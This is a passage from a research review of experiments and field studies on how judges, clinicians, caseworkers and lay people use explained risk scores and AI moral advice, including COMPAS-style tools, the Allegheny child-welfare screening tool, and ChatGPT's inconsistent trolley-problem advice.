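People changed 45% of their estimates. In four cases the average moved significantly towards the rearrest rate, but never even halfway. In the second drug case, respondents could see the 26% figure highlighted and still gave an average estimate of about 50%. They may have had good reasons, since the case summaries covered employment, mental health and drug use, which the scale ignored. The researchers did not compare the estimates with what these six offenders went on to do, so the experiment cannot show whether the second estimates were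 better. It also had no group that estimated twice without seeing a score, so some of the changes may have come from thinking again.

The researchers varied how fully they explained the score. A third of the respondents saw only the total, a third also saw the points the offender had received, and a third saw the possible and actual points for all eight factors. The format made no significant difference to their estimates, although with so few people per format the researchers could have missed a modest effect. Respondents clearly preferred the full breakdown and found it easiest to understand. They also preferred a bar graph of rearrest rates to a table, but the choice between graph and table affected estimates only for the two burglaries, in opposite directions.

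The breakdown may still have been useful in a way the estimates would not show. It showed that the scale gave points for an offender's gender and county, and a defence lawyer can object to such factors only if she knows they counted. The commission later dropped county from the scale.

In *A Balancing Act*, Echeverry used a mock-up of a child-welfare tool to test pictures of risk. She asked 225 people who reported training or experience in social work to imagine answering calls to a child protection hotline. They all read about the same family, which had a risk score of 57.5 out of 100. Some saw a dial and others saw an icon array, which is a grid of small figures with some coloured in. Each picture came with either a percentage or a verbal label. They then rated the case as low, medium or high risk.

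The four groups gave nearly identical ratings. Those who saw a percentage rated the tool slightly more useful, averaging 4.2 out of 5 compared with 3.8 and 3.9 for the two groups with labels (p = 0.04). This was the only significant difference among several survey questions, so it may be due to chance. The study was a student pilot, and Echeverry warns that some people may have claimed experience they lacked to get a gift card.

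The reasons people wrote down are more informative. One participant called the case high risk because the score was "above average", although the survey had not given an average. The average family's score may not be in the middle of the scale. If the score of 57.5 is a probability, the bad outcome will not happen to 42.5% of such children. But the survey put the tool's error rate at 5.5%, so a reader could easily conclude that the prediction about this family was 94.5% reliable.

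Visual aids may matter less than their designers hope. Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating violence risk during testimony*, gave mock jurors numerical estimates of a person's risk of violence. Adding visual aids or examples of base rates (how common violence is overall) did not change how risky the jurors thought the person was. The jurors tended to follow the expert's opinion.

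Portela and colleagues (2024) compared a probability scale with a relative scale, which places a person among other inmates. Lay people estimated the risk of violent reoffending for 11 cases. Most of them then saw the estimate from a machine-learning version of RisCanvi and could revise their own. The experiment measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who does not reoffend. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

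In the second round, seeing the algorithm's estimate raised the average AUC from 0.58 to 0.67 on the probability scale, but only from 0.61 to 0.62 on the relative one. Portela and colleagues conclude that the probability scale leads to more accurate predictions, although the difference between the two was not significant in their own test. A control group of 17 people who never saw the algorithm's estimates reached 0.65. The AUC is also the wrong measure for detecting a misread number, because it depends only on the order of the estimates, so somebody who halved every probability would get the same AUC.

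### Attributions and counterfactuals for lay forecasters

In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) tested two common kinds of explanation on 559 online workers. They trained their own model to predict reoffending, using data on defendants whom COMPAS had scored. Each participant read 30 profiles and rated, from 0 to 10, how likely each defendant was to commit another crime before trial.

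One group saw only the profiles, and another also saw the model's score. The other four groups saw the score with an explanation. For two of them, the explanation was a list of feature attributions computed with SHAP. One group's list included every factor that raised or lowered the score, while the other's included only the strongest factor in each direction. For the last two groups, the explanation was three counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the defendant that the model would have put on the other side of the line between high and lower risk. The counterfactuals could change any of the model's six inputs for one group, but only age, earlier convictions and the seriousness of the charge for the other.

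To measure accuracy, the researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast *f* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the person reoffends and 0 if not. They subtracted it from 1 so that higher is better:

prediction score = 1 − (*f* − *o*)²

A forecast of 70% scores 0.91 if the person reoffends and 0.51 if not. The researchers also measured how much of the gap between unaided people and the model each group closed.

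| Shown with the profile | Prediction score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.76 | 56% |
| Score and all attributions | 0.76 | 54% |
| Score and strongest attributions | 0.75 | 47% |
| Score and varied counterfactuals | 0.75 | 45% |
| Score and restricted counterfactuals | 0.74 | 38% |

The model alone scored 0.80, and the published shares imply about 0.71 for people working without it. Seeing the model's risk score helped, but no explanation significantly improved on that. The results also look poor compared with the 0.75 that anybody would have scored by answering 5 out of 10 for every defendant, since the squared gap is then always 0.25.

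A separate measure captured how far the model influenced each forecast:

influence = (*p* − *b*) / (*r* − *b*)

Here *p* is the person's forecast, *b* is the average forecast for the same defendant by people who saw no score, and *r* is the model's forecast. If unaided people say 40%, the model's forecast is 60% and the participant says 50%, the influence is 0.5. A high value means that people moved towards the model's forecast, whether or not they were right to. Ibrahim and colleagues compared the model's influence on each person with its accuracy on the cases that person saw. In every group, the model had more influence on people who saw cases on which it was more accurate. This happened even without explanations, so it can't be attributed to them.

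Only the group shown the full list of attributions had views of the model's fairness that matched how evenly it had treated black and white defendants in the cases they saw. People's views of its accuracy matched its actual accuracy only in the group shown varied counterfactuals. Each finding is one positive result among many tests, so chance may have produced it.

Varied counterfactuals were also the only explanations that significantly improved forecasts when the model was wrong. But overall, people who saw them did no better than people who saw only the score, and their average was slightly lower. Counterfactuals may have made people trust the model less in general, which would help when it was wrong and hurt when it was right. This is a guess, because the paper does not separately report how people did when the model was right.

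Counterfactuals can expose flaws in an algorithm. One participant commented that the algorithm would have given a defendant a lower score if he had had *more* juvenile charges. Others found the altered defendants too different from the real one, and one complained that the examples left out the reasons for the actual score.

Ben Green and Yiling Chen designed the measures that Ibrahim's team used. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), they asked 1,156 people to forecast whether defendants would be arrested or miss court before trial, and 732 people to forecast whether borrowers would default. One group saw which features had notably raised or lowered the score. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, these explanations did not improve performance. The best forecasts came from people who made their own estimate before they saw the score, which adds to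 the mixed evidence on whether deciding first helps.

In the experiment on defendants, participants scored 0.768 on average and the model scored 0.803. About 32% of the defendants in the sample were arrested or missed court, so a person who answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.78. On average, people would have done better by ignoring the profiles and explanations and using only the base rate, which an explanation of one defendant's score does not normally include.

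Unlike Ibrahim's participants, the people in this experiment did not rely more on the model when it performed better. The findings on race also conflict. Green and Chen found, both in this experiment and in *Disparate Interactions* (also 2019), that people used the scores in ways that were biased against black defendants. Ibrahim's participants lowered the model's scores more for black defendants than for white ones, and the gap was larger when they saw explanations. Some said they had expected the algorithm to be racist. People's existing beliefs about a tool can therefore affect how they use its scores, whatever the explanation contains.

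### How judges read counterfactuals

Because online workers don't decide who goes to jail, Yacoby and colleagues asked eight sitting judges in two US states to think aloud while considering invented defendants modelled on real cases. All worked in districts that use the PSA, and they averaged 16 years on the bench. For each defendant, a judge saw the charge, criminal record, PSA scores and a recommendation, and chose release conditions. The judge then saw counterfactuals and could change the decision.

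A common method of producing a counterfactual is to look for the smallest change that gives a different result:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) = *y′*

Here *x* is the real defendant, *x′* is the altered one, *d* measures how different they are, *f* is the tool and *y′* is the other recommendation. Since the PSA has only nine inputs, the researchers could try every change to a single input and keep those that altered the recommendation. The explanations were therefore faithful, and short enough to read in a few seconds.

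The judges still mistook the altered facts for new information about the defendant, even though they had completed a tutorial and answered comprehension questions. One thought that a man with two missed hearings now had only one. Another, who was shown some changes that would make the recommendation stricter and others that would make it milder, asked, "Is he the less one or is he the more one?" In a real court, such a mistake could lead a judge to detain someone because of a conviction he doesn't have.

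After the first four judges had taken part, the researchers gave the other four a live presentation on what counterfactuals are and how to use them. Nearly all of these judges could explain the idea back to them, but they made the same mistake when they reached the cases. Once the researchers reminded the judges that the changes were hypothetical, they generally ignored the changes. One asked why he should change his decision because of something that hadn't happened. Another kept his decision and felt even surer of it.

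Yacoby and colleagues trace this to legal training. Judges often reason about what would have happened if a defendant had acted differently, for example whether a victim would still have been injured. A counterfactual about the PSA instead describes how the tool would have scored a different person. The judges saw their task as judging the defendant, and from that point of view a hypothetical change to his record is irrelevant.

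The judges had less reason to ignore what the hypothetical changes showed about the recommendation. Several wanted to know what a hypothetical pending charge was for, since a minor charge would matter less to them than a serious one. Any pending charge has the same effect on the PSA score, so a judge who noticed this could give the recommendation less weight when the real pending charge was minor. Only one judge described using the changes in this way, and would ask why the tool was so sensitive if a single change moved the recommendation by several steps.

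The judges may have dismissed the explanations partly because they saw the counterfactuals only after announcing a decision. They also said they relied mainly on the charge and the defendant's record, although some deferred to the PSA when the score was extreme or for consistency. Judges who give the score little weight have little to gain from an explanation of it. The study shows that a faithful explanation can fail badly, but eight judges are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

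### Clinicians and biased diagnostic models

In an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect professionals from bad advice. They had 457 hospital clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For some patients, the clinicians also saw an AI model's estimates of how likely each diagnosis was.

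Some of these estimates came from deliberately biased models, such as one that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly chose 226 clinicians to see explanations with the estimates, while the other 231 saw only the estimates. The explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had supposedly influenced the model.

Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The table shows how their accuracy changed with AI.

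| Model | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data* stresses that clinicians' accuracy fell when they used a biased model, even if they could see its explanations. The explanations gave very little protection from the bad advice, recovering only about 2 of the 11 percentage points lost, a difference that was not statistically significant. On average, they did not make the bad advice more persuasive.

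Jabbour pointed out that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A highlighted area shows which part of the image the model supposedly used, but not what it inferred from it. If the model highlights part of a lung, it may have detected signs of pneumonia there or mistaken harmless shadows for them. A clinician might notice highlighting in an irrelevant place, such as the bones, but would also have to know that this is a warning sign.

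Smaller studies have found similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* includes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when the system also highlighted the areas that had influenced its predictions. The last increase was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias, and one of these surveyed clinicians' opinions rather than testing their decisions.

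*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more favourable result, but all the advice in the experiment was correct, so the result can't show whether clinicians would have caught a mistake. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend testing different kinds of AI error.

Another useful test would keep the advice the same and make only the explanation wrong. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test in ten cases. The developers of the insulin-dosing system shuffled the features and their contributions so that the explanation no longer matched the dose, and did not tell the doctors. If doctors do equally well with shuffled and genuine explanations, the content of the explanations can't be helping them. Ten cases are too few to settle this, but other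 researchers could easily include shuffled explanations in a larger trial.

### Professionals, lay people and real decisions

The RisCanvi experiment compared lay people with professionals, but none of them saw an explanation of the algorithm's estimate. Besides the online workers, Portela and colleagues recruited 25 data scientists and 29 people with a background in criminology or prison work, most of them professionals. Both groups ranked the cases more accurately than the online workers from the start. After seeing the algorithm's estimate, the prison and criminology experts revised 37% of their predictions, the online workers about 26% and the data scientists 13%. Expertise therefore did not make people ignore the algorithm, at least when they considered a case on paper. Some of the experts believed they were using the real RisCanvi, which they knew from work, and this may have affected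 how much they trusted it.

The professionals also questioned the facts that went into the score, which the data scientists generally did not. RisCanvi's items allow only "yes", "maybe" or "no", which the professionals found too crude for real inmates. Some said that at work they occasionally lower the rating on one item to offset a high rating on another, so that the final score matches their own view. An explanation of such a score could correctly report how much each item contributed and still mislead a judge about the inmate, because staff had chosen the ratings partly to produce that score.

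Professionals can also respond differently to the same score depending on the defendant. In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, 340 judges each sentenced one invented defendant, who was either relatively poor or relatively well off. Risk assessment information made the judges less likely to imprison the well-off defendant but more likely to imprison the poor one.

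Invented cases leave out much of what affects real decisions. Nobody goes to prison because of a participant's answer, and participants may not try very hard. Most lay participants in the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues spent less than ten seconds on each case. A real judge hears from lawyers and can ask why a defendant missed a hearing. One judge in Yacoby's study thought a counterfactual might be useful when asking that question.

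Experiments also show the score to every participant, while in a real court the judge may never see it. Pennsylvania introduced a risk assessment tool for sentencing, and the state sentencing commission's own analysis found that it had no effect on sentences. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) attributes this partly to changes the commission made to the tool after years of resistance, and partly to problems in getting the information to judges.

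## Experiments on explained moral verdicts

A forecast that a defendant will reoffend is about an event that either happens or doesn't, but no later event shows whether a care robot should press a competent patient to take medicine she has refused. To count overreliance, researchers need to know which verdicts are wrong. People disagree about that in hard moral cases, so researchers measure something else instead.

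### Substitutes for a right answer

One substitute is to test consistency, by changing a detail that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the verdict changes. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which models favoured inaction and tended to answer "no" more often than "yes", even when rewording had not changed the underlying choice. If a system contradicts itself about the same choice, at least one of its verdicts is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. A system that always gives the same bad answer passes. People also have to agree on which details are irrelevant, and that can itself be a moral dispute.

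Researchers can instead compare verdicts with those of a panel, but this measures conformity to that panel, and another might decide differently. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and ethical frameworks. MedEthEx, the early medical ethics adviser, could therefore only approximate the ethicist who trained it. The three stakeholders in the care robot's case would not agree on what to do at a risk of 63.1%.

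Researchers can restore a right answer to score readers against by planting a factual error in an explanation. The explanation might state that the patient never refused, and researchers could count how many readers notice that this is false. But a reader who catches every such error can still accept a bad argument whose premises are true.

The last substitute is to ask people whether they endorse the verdict on reflection. This is closest to what a good moral adviser should achieve, but the advice may already have changed the views people draw on when they reflect. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) found signs of this in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*.

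### Contradictory advice from ChatGPT

Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, Krügel and colleagues repeatedly asked it whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. The researchers kept three of each and showed each participant one of the six, followed by one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one version, a person can switch a runaway trolley to a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path.

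In both versions, people who read an argument for the sacrifice approved of it more often than people who read an argument against it. In the bridge version, most people in each group agreed with the argument they read. The effect was almost the same whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser.

When asked afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. Yet the judgements they thought they would have made still differed according to which advice they had read. Because the advice was randomly assigned, the two groups probably held similar views beforehand. Many people must therefore have underestimated the advice's influence, and asking them to reflect would not have removed that influence.

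The size of the effect is less certain. As planned, the researchers analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who correctly recalled both the adviser and the advice. People who paid little attention to the advice were probably more likely to forget it, so the effect across all participants may have been smaller. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it shows the difference between the effects of the two kinds of advice but not how much either one influenced people.

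Later work by Ikeda (2024), *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found a similar influence in two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice affected decisions much as expert advice did, but it had less influence on decisions that people based on negative emotions.

### The same verdict with and without reasons

Every ChatGPT answer in the 2023 experiment included an argument, so either the argument or the recommendation alone could have swayed participants. To separate the two, Krügel's team gave 1,269 people advice with or without an argument in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), published in a journal in 2026 as *Justification optional*. Participants found advice with an argument more plausible but didn't follow it more readily. The same was true when the researchers attributed the advice to a human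 moral adviser, so the result isn't limited to chatbots.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) also kept the verdict fixed and varied the reasons, using everyday dilemmas. In one, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it could sell for $300 online. The 663 participants first answered on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one). After trying a chatbot on other problems, they read its recommendation to choose the selfish option and answered again.

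Some participants read sensible reasons, such as that the extra $100 could pay for education. Others read the recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma, which made the text about the same length as the one with sensible reasons. The rest read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply.

| Reasons given for the selfish option | Average movement towards it |
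|---|---|
| Sensible | about 10 points |
| None | 6.9 points |
| Absurd | −6.9 points |

The first figure comes from the published averages for the first two groups combined. Those two groups did not differ significantly, but absurd reasons moved people in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the chatbot, meaning they adopt a view because the chatbot recommends it, unless something in the advice looks clearly wrong. They had not predicted that absurd reasons would backfire, and they advise caution about that result.

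The experiment is weaker evidence that sensible reasons add nothing. The researchers chose a sample large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, or about 9 points here, so they could easily have missed a difference of 3 points. The restatement also mentioned the $300 offer, which is the main reason to sell online. The trolley problem also states that five lives are at stake, and most readers can see why that matters. Reasons might have more effect when they raise something the reader hasn't thought of, or when they come from current models, which write much better arguments than the ones in these experiments. Still, in both experiments the recommendation alone influenced people.

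### Respect for the adviser

An explanation can also change what people think of the adviser, and this effect often differs from its effect on their verdicts. In another study, Landes and colleagues gave 189 people advice written by GPT-4o and attributed it to either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a PhD. People rated the philosopher as more reliable (57.6 out of 100, compared with 51.1 for ChatGPT), but the advice influenced them about equally under either attribution.

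A record of bad advice did not measurably weaken the chatbot's influence. The researchers had 490 people question either a helpful chatbot or one instructed to give useless advice. For example, the useless chatbot told someone with idle teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. People rated its advice at −33 and the helpful chatbot's at 38 on a scale from −50 to 50. But when both chatbots then gave the same sensible advice on a dilemma, the researchers found no significant difference in how much it changed people's judgements.

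Many other studies measure only ratings. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 286 Americans ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act, such as robbing somebody at gunpoint, was or wasn't wrong. In each pair, a student had written one passage and GPT-4 the other, but the researchers didn't reveal this at first. They had chosen the best human passages from the work of 68 students. On average, the number of pairs in which participants agreed more with GPT-4 was about two higher than the number in which they agreed more with the student. For intelligence, the difference was about three pairs in GPT-4's favor. Participants also rated GPT-4 as more trustworthy, but not as more compassionate. Once they knew that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80% of them identified the computer's passage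 more than half the time.

These ratings may partly reflect good writing. GPT-4's passages were somewhat longer, and *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply by other researchers, attributes the result to style. The ratings also don't show that anyone changed their verdict. In the robbery example, both passages condemned the robber, so a reader could prefer one explanation without learning anything new about whether robbery is wrong.

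*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) found that people rated a model's advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than that of the expert who writes The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) made a similar comparison using newer columns, and gave GPT-4 a sample of the columnist's writing so that the styles would match. Readers who didn't know the source found GPT-4's advice more useful in 57% of choices. Ethics scholars and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out an even split. Their choices make it harder to dismiss the ratings as those of naive readers, but advice they find useful can still be wrong.

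People trust a moral adviser less when they know it is an AI rather than a human, according to four studies with 2,604 participants in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025). Participants also trusted both kinds of adviser less when the advice was utilitarian, such as sacrificing one person to save more. People expect AI to give such advice more often than humans do, according to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*. People can also accept an AI's verdict without coming to trust the AI, since even participants who agreed with its decision expected to disagree with it in future more than with a human adviser.

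Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, report that people agreed less with moral justifications that they believed an AI had written, whoever had written them. The researchers call this an anti-AI bias. But participants formed these beliefs themselves, and disliking a justification may have led some to attribute it to an AI. Krügel and colleagues and Landes and colleagues assigned the source label at random and found that it had little or no effect on people's verdicts.

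Wariness may also fade once people see the advice. Meincke and colleagues found that 72.6% of people preferred a human expert before reading any advice, compared with 53.2% of a second group, who had read advice from both sources and were told which source wrote each piece. Part of this difference may come from the wording of the questions, because the first group said whom they would rather consult and the second said which advice was more useful.

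In Wolff's dissertation on moral advice from AI and humans, people who considered the advice helpful were more likely to revise their decisions. But someone who has just changed their mind has an obvious reason to call the advice helpful. Overall, a designer can't infer from low trust that people will resist bad advice, or from high ratings that an explanation has improved their judgement.

### Explanations for either label

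Content moderation comes closer to having right answers, because moderators apply a written definition. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) used 100 tweets that annotators had labelled as hateful or normal. They asked GPT-3 to explain both why each tweet was hateful and why it was not, so one of the two explanations always supported the wrong label. Across several rounds, 2,400 people rated how hateful the tweets were, and those who saw explanations also rated their quality. The table shows how persuasive they found the simplest kind of explanation, on a scale from 1 to 5.

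| Explanation | Tweets labelled hateful | Tweets labelled normal |
|---|---|---|
| Why the tweet is hateful | 3.60 | 3.37 |
| Why the tweet is not hateful | 2.33 | 3.03 |

People found explanations for labelling a normal tweet hateful more persuasive than explanations for labelling it normal. False accusations of hate were almost as convincing as true ones. Defences of hateful tweets were much less convincing, so people did not believe every explanation they read.

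Wang and colleagues report that explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets, compared with a baseline without explanations. One tweet suggested banning Nazis before worrying about what its writer tweets, but GPT-3's explanation was that the tweet was hateful because it "downplays the severity of Nazi ideology". Only three people rated the tweet with this explanation, and two of them gave it 4 out of 5 for hatefulness.

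Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. The label was the majority view of three annotators, and the researchers chose the tweets so that half had split the annotators two to one. A reader whom GPT-3 persuaded to choose the "wrong" label for one of these tweets had agreed with the third annotator. The danger that GPT-3 will mislead readers is clearer for the tweets on which all three annotators agreed.

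Readers seemed less likely to be misled when they saw both explanations side by side, perhaps because they could tell that one argument was weaker, as with the two-sided explanations of exam answers.

### Judging reasons on their merits

The best defence of moral explanations is that they could improve a reader's moral reasoning even if they misdescribe how the system reached its verdict. Landes and colleagues imagine somebody who wants an expensive downhill mountain bike until a friend points out that they would only use it for a flat five-mile ride to work. The buyer can see that this is a good reason not to buy it without trusting the friend's taste in bikes or knowing the friend's motives. Similarly, a chatbot might point out that a patient who refuses treatment understands the consequences. If that is a good reason to respect her refusal, it remains one even if it played no part in producing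 the chatbot's verdict.

Some of the evidence fits this defence. People must have assessed the reasons to some extent, because absurd ones put them off. Sensible advice also influenced people when it came from a chatbot with a bad record, as we would expect if they were judging the advice rather than its source.

But neither experiment that compared sensible reasons with a bare recommendation found the reasons clearly more persuasive, as they should have been if people mainly weighed them. People who read sensible reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink their answers, but such reports are weak evidence because Krügel's participants were such poor judges of what had influenced them.

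A reader also can't weigh an argument properly without knowing what can be said against it. ChatGPT produced arguments for and against the same sacrifice, and GPT-3 generated a defence of whichever label the researchers requested. If a system can produce an equally good argument for either side, the fact that it produced one for a verdict is no evidence for that verdict. A reader who sees only that argument may reason carefully and still reach a conclusion that the opposing one would have changed.

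Researchers could test directly whether advice improves people's reasoning. Suppose somebody decides to sell the laptop online because the advice says the uncle will understand. The researchers could then describe another case, without advice, in which the uncle has already turned down a different laptop because of the promise. Somebody who had thought about the reason would probably answer differently in this case, while somebody who had only adopted the recommendation might not. Neither Krügel and colleagues nor Landes and colleagues gave people new cases like this, so their experiments can't show whether anybody reasoned better afterwards.

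The defence works best when the reader has all the relevant facts, as in the laptop dilemma, and is weaker for content moderation. When Wang and colleagues prompted GPT-3 for the context of the tweet about Nazis, the output described the tweet as a reference to a recent controversy over Twitter's bans. A moderator can judge an argument about the tweet's wording, but not whether this description is true.

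When an explanation relies on a risk score, facts that readers can't check may decide the case. Suppose the care robot explains that the patient runs a 63.1% risk and that preventing serious harm justifies trying again immediately. A nurse can weigh the moral argument herself. If she thinks an immediate second attempt is right once the risk reaches 60%, the threshold in fEDM+'s clinician rules, she will agree. But if the robot has mistaken tiredness for depression and a correct rating would have given 45%, her own values favour waiting, and she has agreed only because the score was wrong.

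An unfaithful explanation makes this mistake harder to find, because it may lead the nurse to check the severity of the illness even though the rating of the patient's mental state raised the score.

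## Observation of caseworkers and clinicians who use explained scores

Outside experiments, people who use a risk score can also phone somebody, search a database or ask a colleague, and they have supervisors and other cases waiting. Researchers have studied these conditions most closely in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a model helps child protection hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate.

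The county introduced the model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in August 2016. The web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, from the county's Department of Human Services (DHS), still describes it as in use. Allegheny County DHS (2024) reported more than 80 intake decisions a day and listed similar tools in Los Angeles County and parts of Colorado. The tool remains contested. NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that opposes it, reports that a federal judge has refused to dismiss a lawsuit by a disabled couple over the removal of their child.

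### What the score predicts

After taking a call and looking up the family's records, a call screener runs the tool and sees a score from 1 to 20, with no reasons for it. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes scores of 1 to 9 as low, 10 to 14 as medium and 15 to 20 as high. For some of the highest-risk cases, the screen instead shows a message that an investigation is mandatory. A supervisor makes the final decision and can override the message, but has to record why.

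Until late 2018, the number screeners saw could be a forecast of either of two events. One model predicted whether somebody would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate. The tool ran both models for every child in the report and displayed only the highest score. If one child scored 1 and 15 and a sibling scored 10 and 3, the screener saw 15, with no indication of which child or event it referred to.

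Showing the highest of several results also raises the displayed scores. Each model sorted children into 20 groups of equal size, so about 30% would score 15 or more on either model alone. But *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports that 58% of the children were in the high band.

Allegheny County (2019) describes the second version's score as a prediction of foster care placement, but on its web page the department calls it the likelihood of "harm within two years". These differ because a child can suffer harm that nobody discovers, and placement depends partly on what the agency itself does. One screener pointed out that an investigation increases the chance of removal, since only the agency can remove children. Screeners mainly want to know whether the child is safe now, which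 even a faithful explanation of the score would not tell them.

### What staff did when the scores were wrong

For about the first year and a half, some scores were wrong because the database returned zeros when the tool looked up certain facts about a family. The tool could therefore miss a history that staff could see in the same records. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with the ones shown on screen. Most errors were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the mandatory message.

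Staff did respond to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but afterwards their choices followed the score more closely. Among cases whose corrected score called for the mandatory message, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They also treated cases with the same displayed score differently, depending on whether the score was right:

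| On the screen | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Mandatory message, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory message shown in error | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, too low | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | about 30% |

The corrected score could itself be a poor guide to danger, so De-Arteaga and colleagues also checked what investigators did next. Investigators accepted for services more than half of the families whose displayed score was between 11 and 15 but too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range. The staff had therefore picked out families that an investigator, after a visit, also thought needed help.

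More than half of the messages that mistakenly marked an investigation as mandatory still led to one. Staff were also worse at catching scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Below the top band, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct ones.

The results do not show that anybody noticed an error, either. A screener who ignored the tool and read the records would also have followed the corrected scores more closely than the displayed ones. Among cases that should have carried the mandatory message, staff investigated about the same share however low the displayed score was. If the score had caused the rise from 58% to 71%, a mistakenly low score should have made an investigation less likely.

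De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that explaining the scores could have helped or harmed screeners' decisions. A faithful explanation would have listed "past referrals: 0". A screener who had read the family's long file would have spotted the error at once, but a busier one might have concluded that the family had no file.

### Guessing at the causes of a score

Child welfare staff in Allegheny County who were given risk scores without reasons made up their own reasons for them. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors there. They watched only 21 recommendations or decisions that involved the scoring tool, so much of the evidence comes from what staff said about their work.

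The screeners bet on what a score would be before running the tool. Some tested a relative's effect on the score by running the tool without that person and then again with them. The screeners correctly worked out that past referrals raise the score, but they also believed that more people in a report meant a higher score, although a larger number of children lowers it. One screener told the researchers that the allegations had no effect, then added new allegations to a case and saw the score go up. A supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 without any apparent change in the inputs.

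The county had deliberately told staff little about the model so that they could not adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. Yet one worker, who believed that allegations affected the score, avoided entering too many in case they raised it unfairly. Withholding the explanation also left staff to correct for factors that they had sometimes misjudged.

Many of the screeners' reasons for overruling the tool were better founded. In one case, a high score seemed to come mainly from a father's record, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low but the caller had described a worrying relative who was staying with the family. Parents in custody disputes sometimes report each other repeatedly, and each report can raise the score. An experiment that gives people and the model the same facts leaves out this kind of knowledge.

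Such judgements may also have reduced racial disparities. In Stapleton and colleagues' corrected figures, investigating every score of 15 or more would have covered 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. The gap was 7.1 points with staff deciding, and had been 7.8 points before the tool was introduced. Staff therefore prevented a wider gap by not following the score automatically, but these figures are weak evidence on whether the tool made their decisions fairer. *Better Together?* (2025) tested the effect of access to a risk score in a field experiment on child protection and found that it reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children.

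It is unclear whether staff or the tool predicted better. The original study found the tool 4.5 points more accurate than staff, but with the county's corrected data the tool was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion from this comparison.

### Following a score without believing it

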